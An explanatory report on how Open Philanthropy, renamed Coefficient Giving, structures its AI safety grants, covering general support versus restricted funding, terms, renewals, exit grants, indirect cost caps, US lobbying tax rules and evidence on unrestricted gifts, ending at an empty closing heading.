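# How Open Philanthropy structures its AI grants over time: general support, multi-year terms, renewals and exit grants

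## Who gives the money and what the public record shows

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is an American philanthropic adviser and grantmaker. Many records of its grants still carry the old name. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. When it funds an organisation in that field, its staff decide how much to give, whether the organisation may spend the money freely, how long the money should last and how much of the organisation's yearly budget it should cover. As the money runs out, they decide whether to give more.

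Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), with Tuna and Moskovitz still its main donors. Before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, its *Governance* page said that they funded most of its grants and covered its running costs, and that Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. By the time the new name was announced, Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion across all causes with the organization's help (Coefficient Giving 2025). Other donors gave over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and a key reason for the new name was that the organization wanted to work with more of them.

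The AI programme also has a new name. Older grant pages list AI grants under the focus area "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that this became "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025.

### The bodies that pay

The people who choose the grants and the bodies that pay them are legally separate. Staff who investigate grants mostly work for Coefficient Giving LLC, a company whose board includes both Tuna and Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the LLC generally does not pay grants directly. It recommends each one to another body, which carries out legal checks and sends the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* names the main kinds:

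- the Good Ventures Foundation
- donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity that pays out grants on a donor's recommendation (Coefficient Giving uses the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust)
- Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc, a public charity of its own
- the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a "social welfare organization" under US tax law, a legal form with more freedom to lobby than a charity has.

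This is why grant pages use the phrase "recommended a grant", and why a grantee may receive money from an institution it has never dealt with. The paying institution rarely affects whether a grant is funded. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving has conditionally approved have received funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. For a US charity, the payer's identity does have tax effects, which influence how much of its budget one funder can safely cover.

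### The size of the AI programme

Coefficient Giving's 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives yearly totals for its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". The organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

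Biosecurity is separate and much smaller, at $65 million in 2025. The description leaves unclear where AI policy work, which Coefficient Giving also funds, is counted. The totals are commitments, so they may exceed what has been paid. In the same post, Coefficient Giving reported a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If the full amount of such a grant counts in the year it is approved, part of the 2026 total is money for 2027 and later. Coefficient Giving doesn't explain in the post how it counts multi-year grants, so the increase from $351 million to $1 billion may reflect longer grants as well as more and larger ones.

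Outside tallies differ from the official totals, mostly because they count different sets of grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, reports about $400 million across 226 grants in 2025. It uses the public entries of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly, so it probably includes some work that the $351 million does not. The next largest funder in the digest, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. An earlier count of the grants database, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, found only $28 million for technical AI safety that year, far below the official $168 million. More than two months of the year remained, the category excluded most of what the official figure covers, and grants often reach the database months late.

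### The terms, with an invented grantee

Suppose an AI safety charity, the Larkfield Institute, spends $2 million a year, and Coefficient Giving awards it $1 million for **general support**. Larkfield may spend this on any part of its charitable work, including salaries, rent, or a project conceived after the award.

The **term** is the period the grant should cover. Coefficient Giving's $1 million pays for half of Larkfield's budget if the term is one year, or a quarter of its budget each year if the term is two years.

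Suppose Larkfield also receives $300,000 to build a particular test of AI systems. This is a **restricted grant**, which Larkfield may spend only on that project. If the project costs $250,000, Larkfield cannot move the other $50,000 to its general budget. In its FAQ for grantees, Coefficient Giving tells holders of restricted grants to return unused money or ask for an extension.

Most awards also have a legal termination date, by which the grantee must have spent the money or "formally committed" it, for instance through a signed contract or purchase order. Other awards have no such date, and the grantee can keep using the money for the same project until it runs out. The termination date is in the award documents but not in the public summary, which gives only the term, if it mentions time at all.

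Six months into the first grant, Larkfield's computing bills turn out higher than planned, and Coefficient Giving adds $200,000. Money added while an earlier grant is still running is called a **supplement**. Towards the end of the term, the staff investigate Larkfield again and may approve a **renewal**, a new grant that continues the support. If they decide not to continue, they may make an **exit grant**, a final grant that usually gives the organisation about a year to find other donors or wind down.

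### How to read a grant page

Good Ventures' page *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* illustrates most of these terms. It records a grant to a San Francisco research and advocacy group. The fields at the top give the award date, October 2023, and the amount, $1,866,559. A short text says that the grant is for general support, "follows Open Philanthropy's April 2023 support", and is an exit grant for approximately one year of operations.

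Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* follows the other common pattern. The think tank received a grant of $11,510,081 "over two years" in April 2025, following support in April 2024. That averages about $5.8 million a year, but the page has no payment schedule, so the amount paid in either year may differ.

Three phrases need some care.

If a grant summary doesn't include the words "over N years," the grant may be for one year, or the summary may omit the term.

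The phrase **"This follows our … support"** confirms only that there was an earlier grant, because it is used for both renewals and supplements. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy made two general-support grants to GovAI, a research group on AI governance: $600,000 over three years and $400,000 over two. GovAI received another award in February 2025, which Good Ventures describes as two general-support grants totaling $2,995,207, following the November support. Because the November grants still had most of their terms to run, the February money looks like a supplement by the definitions above, but the wording is the same as for a renewal after the earlier grant has run out.

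A published grant amount can cover several grants, as it does for GovAI in February 2025. It can also change after publication. Open Philanthropy's entry for ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, ends with a note that the grant amount "was updated in May 2025", but doesn't give the earlier figure. A reader who sees only the final version cannot tell whether the change was a correction or additional money.

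### What the public record leaves out

None of these pages shows the grantee's total budget. To work out what share of it the grant covers, a reader has to find the budget in tax filings or the grantee's own accounts, then match the financial year to the grant term.

The reasons behind the grants are also mostly missing from the public record. In its early years, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth write-up of each grant, including the funder's hopes and reservations. It stopped doing this by default in September 2016, partly because clear writing took up staff time. The short summaries that followed describe what the grantee does but rarely give reasons for the grant's size or length. The Center for AI Safety page includes the words "exit grant" but doesn't explain why support was ending.

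The public record has contained even less about each grant since mid-2025. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that the organisation wrote a summary page for most grants from 2012 until then, and now relies on a database for each fund. A grant's term and any exit label usually appeared on the summary page. A typical row in Good Ventures' database has a title, an organisation, a topic, a month and an amount. The length of a recent grant is therefore often public only if the funder or the grantee announces it.

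Some grants never appear in the public record. Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for leaving a grant out: publishing it could endanger the grantee, publishing it could harm the grantee's work (for instance, by letting opponents of a policy campaign prepare against it), or the grantee wanted privacy. Coefficient Giving describes such omissions as rare.

A list of grants does not show refusals, or decisions not to renew unless an exit grant went with them. This is the most serious gap for studying renewals. The record shows which organisations received another grant but omits most of those that asked for one and did not get it, so nobody can calculate a renewal rate from it.

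### A count of grant labels

The table is a small count from the older summaries, covering every AI entry on three pages of Open Philanthropy's grant listings. Most of the grants appear to date from 2024 and early 2025, but the one to the Center for AI Safety dates from October 2023. The entries on two of the pages name the AI focus area. Most of Open Philanthropy's entries on the third page don't name a focus area, so the table includes the five whose descriptions concern AI.

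| Grantee | Amount | "General support" | Stated term | "Exit grant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | $2,000,000 | – | 2 years | – |
| Good Ancestors (two grants) | $580,236 | – | 2 years | – |
| RAND Corporation | $6,000,000 | – | none | – |
| University of Oxford | $264,666 | – | 2 years | – |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,866,559 | yes | about 1 year | yes |
| Virtue AI | $30,000 | – | none | – |
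| GovAI | $600,000 | yes | 3 years | – |
| GovAI | $400,000 | yes | 2 years | – |
| Global Shield (two grants) | $2,320,000 | – | 2 years | – |
| Tony Blair Institute | $636,000 | – | 2 years | – |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 | yes | 2 years | – |
| Friedrich Schiller University Jena | $828,979 | – | 2 years | – |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $35,000 | – | none | – |
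| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | – | none | – |

Of the 14 entries, four have the label "general support", nine state a term of more than one year and one is an exit grant. Three of the four general-support entries run for two or three years, as do six of the other ten, so longer terms are common for both general and project money.

By value, general support comes to $5.9 million of $19.6 million, or 30%. A second list gives only titles and amounts for 25 grants from around 2025. Three of the titles contain the words "general support", and those grants account for $8.7 million of the $27.9 million that Open Philanthropy shows there, or 31%. The two lists can't be added together without double-counting, because the entries for Good Ancestors and Global Shield appear in both. In the second list, general support makes up a much larger share by value than by number because many of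 the project grants are small, such as $20,000 for competition prizes and $37,000 to improve a set of tests.

Grantees could probably spend more of the money flexibly than the amount labelled "general support". RAND's $6 million, the largest item in the table, doesn't have that label, but it was a gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He assigned it to the centre that works on technology and security policy. Counting that gift raises the flexible share of the table from 30% to about 60%. The second list includes a similar case, a $1,557,000 grant titled "Operating Expenses" to Timaeus, a research group.

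The table has only 14 entries, compared with 226 public grants in 2025, and they were not chosen at random. It omits grants on the same three pages to AI safety training programmes such as ARENA, because Open Philanthropy filed them under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" rather than its AI programme. Another exit grant, of $582,000 to the education charity FABRIC, also came from that area. All 14 entries predate the growth in 2026, when Coefficient Giving made most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks.

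## Choosing between general support and a restricted grant

A restricted grant normally comes with an agreed budget. In its FAQ for institutions, Coefficient Giving offers a budget template and says a detailed budget speeds up payment. The grantee can't use the grant to cover anything it spent before the award's effective date, which by default is the day the last party signs.

Once the work has started, the grantee needs the funder's agreement for any significant change. Suppose the Larkfield Institute, the invented charity from the previous section, wants to spend its $300,000 on two small tests of AI systems instead of one large one. It would write to its programme officer, and Coefficient Giving might have to amend the grant documents. If the project were running late, Larkfield would need to request an extension at least a month before the termination date.

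With general support, Larkfield could switch projects without asking, though any termination date in its award would still apply.

### Indirect costs

Restricting a grant also limits how much it can contribute to running the organisation. Indirect costs are expenses that a grantee can't assign to a single project, such as its accounts department or shared office space. At universities, Coefficient Giving pays indirect costs of up to 10% of a project's direct costs, and it calls this limit non-negotiable. For other organisations, the limit is typically 15%.

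A university project with $1 million in direct costs, mostly salaries and computing, can add up to $100,000 for indirect costs, for a total grant of $1.1 million. If the university puts the project's indirect costs at $400,000, it has to cover the other $300,000 itself. A nonprofit with the same direct costs could usually add $150,000. The cap is a percentage of direct costs, not of the whole grant, so a university that receives $1 million in total can use at most $90,909 of it for indirect costs.

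Open Philanthropy had the university cap before it was renamed Coefficient Giving. Its *Course Development Grants*, an offer to professors who wanted to develop new courses, describes the cap as a general policy. The Cooperative AI Foundation, another funder in the field, has the same limit, according to its *Research Grants 2025*.

An organisation that relies on project grants may be unable to cover its indirect costs under these caps. If $400,000 of Larkfield's $2 million budget were indirect, project grants that fully covered the other $1.6 million would add at most $240,000 towards indirect costs. Larkfield would have to find the remaining $160,000 elsewhere. General support isn't tied to a project budget, so these caps don't apply and Larkfield could spend the money on rent or an accountant.

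### The US rules on lobbying

Tax law gives a private foundation a reason to prefer general support when a charity lobbies. A private foundation, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, owes tax on money it spends to influence legislation. Public charities may lobby within limits, so a foundation needs to know when the law will treat a grantee's lobbying as the foundation's own.

Under the Treasury regulation *Propaganda influencing legislation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), a general support grant to a public charity creates no tax as long as the foundation hasn't earmarked it for lobbying. A grant is earmarked if the two sides have agreed, in writing or orally, to use the money for specific purposes. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies a state legislature on mental health law. The foundation owes no tax, even if the charity later spends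 the grant on that lobbying. The IRS guidance page *General support grants to public charities* gives the same rule and example.

For a project grant, the foundation must not earmark money for lobbying, and its total grants to the project for a given year also can't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget for that year. If a charity budgets $200,000 for a project, including $20,000 for lobbying, the ceiling is $180,000. A grant of $150,000 is safe, but a grant of $200,000 leaves the foundation with a taxable expenditure of $20,000. The same $200,000 given as general support, with no earmark, would not be taxed.

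For a grant of several years, the foundation may count either what it pays each year or an equal share of the total. It must use the same method throughout. In another of the regulation's examples, a foundation gives $300,000 over three years to a project on child care:

| Year | Project budget | Lobbying | Ceiling | Foundation pays | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
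| 2 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The foundation owes no tax if it counts the grant in equal shares, because the grant then never exceeds the ceiling. Counting it by payments would put the grant $10,000 over in the first year. The IRS's *Specific project grants* confirms both the ceiling and that the foundation may choose either method.

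A foundation can rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. Suppose a charity plans to spend half of a $100,000 yearly project budget on lobbying but spends $90,000 on it. A foundation that paid $40,000 in good faith owes no tax for that year. If the foundation learns about the overspending, pays another $40,000 anyway, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the second payment is taxable.

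Much policy research falls outside these limits. The regulation exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", which may favour a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. An AI policy institute could therefore publish a report that favours licensing AI developers, and it would not count as lobbying if it met that standard.

Some funders restrict lobbying more than the law requires. *Project Grant Rule* (2023), a guide from Alliance for Justice, a US association that advises nonprofits on advocacy, reports that many funders ban lobbying with any grant other than general support. The ban protects the funder but makes the grantee's work harder, and it is often unnecessary if the funder keeps its grant within the project's non-lobbying budget.

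The ceiling also matters less when a public charity pays the grant, because public charities have looser rules. The donor-advised funds that Coefficient Giving uses are at public charities. According to Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change*, a public foundation can earmark a grant for lobbying, although the money then counts towards the foundation's own lobbying limit. If a US charity's work involves lobbying, Coefficient Giving asks when and where the charity will have to disclose who paid the grant.

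### Which grantees get which form

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, gives the fullest recent account of how the choice between general support and a restricted grant works in the AI programme. Coefficient Giving offered general support to existing organisations but held them to a higher standard than project applicants, because a whole organisation is harder to assess. It looked for a solid record of relevant work, up-to-date accounts and a sensible cash reserve. It also expected the organisation's plans to stay close to what had already worked, and advised groups with very different plans to apply for a project grant.

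That advice limits how freely a grantee can use general support in practice. The grantee may legally change course, but it gets the money partly by persuading the funder that it won't change much. A team that already knows it wants to try something new will probably get a restricted grant.

Coefficient Giving discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad or multiple aims, though it would consider one created for a single well-defined project. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research was more open to new organisations. It offered money to start research organisations, with more checks and a higher bar than for other grants. General support was for existing research groups outside universities.

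These policies apply to particular calls, and other parts of Coefficient Giving have been keener on new organisations. The University at Albany's *Co-Efficient Giving*, a notice of a call on health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, describes the funder as "especially excited by the prospect of seeding new organizations".

Some groups receive both general support and restricted grants. The London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre, received £640,000 over two years for a coworking space and £563,600 in general support. In March 2025 it received a further £1,268,000 in general support, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*.

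A grantee's legal status affects how closely a funder has to track the money. According to the IRS, a private foundation that gives to an organisation that isn't a public charity generally has to exercise "expenditure responsibility" or pay tax. Expenditure responsibility involves extra checks and reports on how the grantee uses the money. For a foreign nonprofit, Coefficient Giving usually has to follow this process or establish that the group is equivalent to a US public charity. Either option commonly takes 45 to 90 days. A new group can sometimes avoid the delay by working under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money on its behalf.

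Universities mostly receive grants for specific projects, which makes sense when a funder is interested in only one of a university's hundreds of labs. Open Philanthropy's university grants include $1,650,000 over three years for Scott Aaronson's research at the University of Texas at Austin and $100,000 for a summer bootcamp at UC Berkeley on probing AI systems for weaknesses. The 2025 technical call also offered start-up packages for new academic labs, which are broader than a grant for one study but still tie the money to a particular researcher.

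#### University "gifts"

A few awards to universities are labeled "gift". For example, Open Philanthropy made a gift of $264,666 over two years to the University of Oxford for a project on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft. The purpose and the period make it look like a project grant, so the label alone doesn't show how freely Oxford could spend the money.

Universities have their own definitions of gifts and sponsored awards. Under Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Policy* (2011), the university keeps unspent gift money, generally has no deadline for spending it and has wide discretion over the details. A gift can still be for a particular department or professor. A sponsored award usually has a specific plan, a budget and an end date, after which unspent money typically goes back to the sponsor. The sponsor may also examine individual expenses and demand repayment.

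A researcher might prefer the gift label because the two kinds of money can carry different overhead charges. Harvard forbids its staff to consider those charges when classifying an award. The University of California also bars employees from mislabelling money to avoid indirect costs or gift fees. A funder that wants to make a gift therefore has to give up control over the work as well as call the money a gift.

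#### General support with named uses

Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* is a different kind of mixed case. In March 2025, the AI policy group SeedAI received $1,610,178 for general support, "including" its work on AI testing policy and on technologies that reduce risks or strengthen society's resilience. The wording leaves unclear whether these two areas are the reason for the grant or a condition of it.

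The first reading fits better because "including" normally introduces examples and the whole award is titled general support. If the award agreement required SeedAI to spend the money on those areas, the grant would be restricted in practice, and a private foundation would have to consider the project ceiling.

### Flexibility and control

General support is most useful when the plan is likely to be wrong. An AI safety team that applies for money to study one generation of models may be working with the next before the grant ends. General support lets the team drop a weak project as soon as it sees the problem, while under a project grant it has to negotiate the change with the funder and may be tempted to finish work it no longer believes in. General support also pays for finance, hiring and management, which capped project budgets only partly cover.

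The case for restricting a grant is strongest when the recipient is a large organisation with many programmes. A funder may admire a think tank's AI team but have no view, or a poor one, of its other work. Restricting the grant lets the funder support the team without endorsing everything else, and makes the results easier to judge when the grant ends.

But a restriction changes what Larkfield does only if the project wouldn't otherwise have happened, or would have been smaller. Suppose Larkfield had already set aside $250,000 of its own for the test. If a restricted grant of that amount paid for the test instead, Larkfield could then spend its own money on something the funder would have refused to support.

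A funder can also restrict the money to a programme and leave the details to the people who run it. Alliance for Justice describes this as flexible support for a programme within a larger organisation. The $6 million gift to RAND worked in a similar way once RAND's president had assigned the money to the technology and security centre. This arrangement lets a team change its research plans, but it does not help the wider organisation's finances.

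### Evidence from MacKenzie Scott's gifts

The best evidence on large unrestricted gifts comes from outside AI. In *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, Walsh (2025) studied 567 US nonprofits that received money from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott between 2020 and 2022. The average gift was $8.4 million, about as much as the average recipient's 2019 revenue. Most recipients had little or no warning, so they had little chance to change their spending in advance.

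Walsh matched each recipient to four nonprofits with similar spending, donations, grantmaking and staff numbers in the years before the gift. She compared how the two groups changed afterwards, a method called difference-in-differences. This comparison measures the effect of the gift if the groups would otherwise have continued on parallel paths, as they had since 2012.

By the end of the second year after the gift, recipients had attracted extra contributions equal to 64% of the average gift, and their additional spending had reached 106% of it. For each dollar of the gift, they spent about 26 cents more on grants to other organisations and individuals, 32 cents more on pay and 47 cents more on other costs.

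Walsh found no significant increase in the share of spending that charities devoted to overhead (administration and fundraising) after they received unrestricted money. Her estimate was a rise of 0.75 percentage points with a standard error of 0.57, which makes a rise of much more than two points unlikely. This goes against a common argument for unrestricted money. Many people in philanthropy believe that project grants leave charities with too little for overhead, in which case recipients should have raised its share once they were free to. Charities with more restricted income beforehand did not respond differently.

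Pay rose by 9% for the highest-paid employee, 13.6% for the next four and 5.8% for other staff. Walsh calculates that if the raises were permanent and the extra contributions were not, raises for the top five would eventually take 23 cents of every dollar of the gift and those contributions. She sees this as a possible sign that managers benefited at donors' expense, but she didn't test whether better pay improved the work or helped keep staff.

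The evidence on savings is less clear. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) is the Center for Effective Philanthropy's study of Scott's gifts. The center had received $10 million from her but used other donors' money for the research. Two years after the gift, the median recipient had enough cash to cover twice as many months of expenses as comparable nonprofits, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Nonprofits Manage MacKenzie Scott's Mega Gifts*. Walsh, however, found no significant change in reserves.

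The two results conflict less than they appear to. Walsh's estimate for liquid savings suggests larger reserves but is very imprecise. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues chose their comparison group by budget, issue area and sources of revenue, not by earlier reserves. Because Scott looked for charities with stable finances, some of the difference in reserves may have existed before the gifts.

Neither study compares an unrestricted gift with a restricted one of the same size. Walsh compares a large gift with no gift, so the growth in spending and donations can't be attributed specifically to the lack of restrictions. Her overhead result is more informative about restrictions, but it is an average, so some charities may have badly needed administrative money.

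AI research groups also differ from the charities in the sample, which had an average of 196 employees and yearly expenses of $22.3 million. Walsh left out universities, and only 8% of the organisations that Smith Arrillaga and colleagues surveyed were research organisations. Scott's gifts were one-off surprises, whereas an AI safety group with general support usually hopes for a renewal and knows that its funder is watching. The pay result may apply least, since AI safety groups compete for staff with AI companies and a raise may keep a researcher from leaving. I expect the overhead result to apply better to a large policy institute than to a team of six with no finance manager.

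Research on scientists is closer to the subject. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives biologists longer, larger and more open-ended funding than a typical project grant. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes earlier work which found that these biologists were more likely to change direction, and that they published more papers with very high citation counts and more with very low ones. This suggests that they took more risks in their research and failed more often as a result.

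Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, a critical essay on that work, calls the reported effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would scale beyond the small elite the institute funds. The comparison also can't separate the effect of looser terms from that of extra money and time. It is stronger evidence for giving freedom to researchers with exceptional records than for giving general support to every AI safety group, a distinction that Coefficient Giving's higher bar already roughly reflects.

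## Setting the length of a grant

In its early years, Open Philanthropy started new groups with small grants. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, explained why in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3* (2015). For a small team with very little track record, $100,000 to $250,000 often seemed enough to pay for a year or two of full-time work. The results could then justify a larger grant from Open Philanthropy or another funder.

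Karnofsky saw two problems with giving such a team more. A small grant pushed the team to plan carefully and look for other donors, and a large one would remove that pressure. A large grant might also encourage the team to build capacity too early. A group of three that receives $5 million may hire 20 people for a research plan that six months of work would have shown to be wrong.

However, Karnofsky described staff time as scarcer than money, which favoured fewer and larger grants because each one needs investigating. Open Philanthropy therefore mostly made small grants after a light investigation and major grants after a long one. For a small grant, he wanted to be excited about either the idea or the people, but he thought it important to assess both for the biggest grants.

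### The grant to Resolution

In July 2026, a month after its launch, the nonprofit Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, 640 times the top of Karnofsky's range. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calling the commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

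Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Confirmation of the grant came six weeks after the first conversation.

This is less of a break with the 2015 reasoning than the amount suggests. Karnofsky hesitated to make large grants without a sense of the track record of "the organization or team", and Resolution's team had a track record. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Other founders came from the institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million research programme, and from the research group Timaeus.

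The conditional money also reduces the risk of growing too early. In its launch post, Resolution said it wanted 40 to 80 staff within two years, which is hard for any new organisation. If hiring goes badly, Coefficient Giving can keep up to a third of the grant. Resolution mentions no condition about research results, so the arrangement probably protects Coefficient Giving better against slow hiring than against a failed research programme.

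The funder's attitude to risk has changed more clearly. Coefficient Giving now wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction, and it considers it part of its job to help create missing organisations. It has less need for a trial period if it already trusts the founders and believes there is little time.

### How long AI grants last

The table compares some of the larger AI grants that have a stated term and includes Resolution's grant for contrast. The last column is a simple average.

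| Grantee | Awarded | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| Neil Thompson's group, MIT | after November 2020 | $13,277,348 | 4 years | $3.3 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years | $10 million |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | 2 years | $5.8 million |
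| Resolution | 2026 | $160,000,000 | none stated | – |

The missing term makes Resolution's grant hard to compare with the others. If Resolution spent the base evenly over two years, it would have $54 million a year, more than five times what OpenAI received per year. Over four years, it would have $27 million a year.

The longest term, five years, went to a new academic centre with modest yearly funding. Open Philanthropy's staff made this commitment even though they were uncertain how the centre would develop. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, they gave a 50% chance that after two years it would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

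The amount limited what Open Philanthropy stood to lose. Stuart Russell, the professor who led the centre, thought it could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. At that higher rate, the five-year grant would have lasted less than ten months. The grant gave the centre a secure base of funding, but Russell would have needed other money to bring it to full size.

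#### OpenAI's three years

Open Philanthropy (2017) committed $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. The main purpose was to form a partnership with OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined its board. Staff planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the term, when they would consider a renewal. They would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

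OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, before the three-year grant ended. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the final review, and its database shows no later grant to OpenAI. The lack of a renewal is weak evidence that staff judged the grant a failure, because OpenAI could raise far more from investors by then.

The length of the grant may have affected the timing of that change. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reread messages from the time and spoken with Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, so its next fundraising and its for-profit arm would have come sooner. If so, the grant gave OpenAI some extra time as a nonprofit but did not prevent the change.

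#### The usual term

Most AI grants are shorter than those at the top of the table. According to a summary of Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, grants typically range from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years, and may be renewed or expanded if the project succeeds. Eight of the 14 older AI entries counted in the first section were for two years.

Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* calls two years the "standard and preferred grant duration", though applicants may ask for a shorter or longer term if the project needs one. The AI programme seems to follow much the same practice but has not published it as a rule.

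The farm animal programme also makes a few "experimental" grants, which are the closest current equivalent to Karnofsky's seed grant. They provide up to $300,000 for at most two years, need no budget and involve only one check-in. Unlike a seed grant, an experimental grant can't be renewed, even if the group does well.

### What a longer term buys

The main benefit of a longer term is that the grantee can make firmer promises to the people it wants to hire. Open Philanthropy gave this reason in 2016, when it expected long-term support to make recruiting easier for Russell. It also made the four-year MIT grant partly so that Thompson could hire staff. That grant followed one earlier grant for his work, in November 2020.

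Grantees make the same argument. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in commitments from Coefficient Giving and several other funders in 2025, and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says the money lets the nonprofit offer "competitive, long-term positions". A fundraising announcement is weak evidence. FAR.AI also credits the variety of its funders, and that variety would offer some protection even if each grant were short.

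Fewer renewals also save time. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months and often need more of the applicant's time. A renewal can be quicker than a first investigation.

In 2024, the median wait between formal approval and payment was 22 days for US nonprofits, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities outside the US. A foreign university on one-year grants could therefore spend a large part of each year applying for the next grant or waiting to be paid.

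These published times may be out of date for AI. The farm animal programme takes up to three months to decide on its standard two-year grants, so the estimate of four to six months probably applies to larger or more complicated commitments. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant investigator, the staff member who argues for it. In one case, staff approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Long grants save less staff time when investigations are shorter, though the organisation still describes staff time as the main limit on its work.

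Some large foundations have decided to commit for longer. In November 2026 the Ford Foundation announced that at least half of its yearly programme grant budget would go to general support lasting three to five years. Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) points out that a three-year grant that covers only a project can still leave a charity struggling to pay its finance staff. Larkfield needs a grant that is both long and loosely restricted before it can promise an accountant a job.

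Ford's policy reflects one foundation's belief and isn't evidence that longer grants produce better work. The Howard Hughes research is inconclusive because it can't isolate the effect of grant length.

### One three-year grant or three one-year grants

Suppose Coefficient Giving is willing to pay Larkfield $1 million a year. It can approve $3 million for three years at once, or approve $1 million at a time and investigate again each year.

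| | One three-year grant | Three one-year grants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at the start | $3 million | $1 million |
| Investigations | 1 | 3 |
| Total time under investigation | 4–6 months | 3–9 months |
| Larkfield's time | more than 20 hours | about 60 hours |
| Secured funding left after six months | 30 months | 6 months |

If the longer investigation took 40 hours of Larkfield's time, the three-year grant would save it about 20 hours over three years, or half a week of one person's work. Quick renewals would make the saving smaller. Coefficient Giving may save more, since it repeats the work across many grantees, but it doesn't publish how many staff hours an investigation takes.

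The larger difference is in the last row. Suppose a researcher will leave an AI company for Larkfield only if two years of salary are secure. Larkfield can promise that at any time in the first year of the three-year grant, but it can never do so with one-year grants unless it has reserves or another donor.

To provide this security, the funder gives up the right to stop. Under one-year grants, if there is a one-in-five chance at each yearly decision that staff would choose not to continue, Larkfield gets the first $1 million for certain, the second with 80% probability and the third with 64% probability. The expected cost is $2.44 million, so the right to stop saves the funder $560,000 on average compared with the $3 million three-year grant.

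An exit grant would reduce that saving. If Coefficient Giving gave Larkfield a final $1 million when it stopped funding, stopping after the first year would cost $2 million in total, and stopping after the second would cost the full $3 million. The expected cost over the three years would rise to $2.8 million, so the right to stop would save only $200,000. Committing for longer therefore costs a funder less extra if it usually gives generous exit grants.

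On these figures, the three-year grant is better if the hires it makes possible are worth more than $200,000 to $560,000 over the period. One good researcher might be worth that. The result depends heavily on the one-in-five chance, which could easily be one in two for a new group with an untested plan, so a funder might start with a short grant and lengthen the term once it knows the team.

The funder can also combine the two approaches. It could promise three years of funding but make the last year conditional, as it did with part of Resolution's grant, or it could renew early so that Larkfield always had at least a year of funding left. Either arrangement would protect most of Larkfield's plans while leaving the funder a chance to stop.

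### If transformative AI is near

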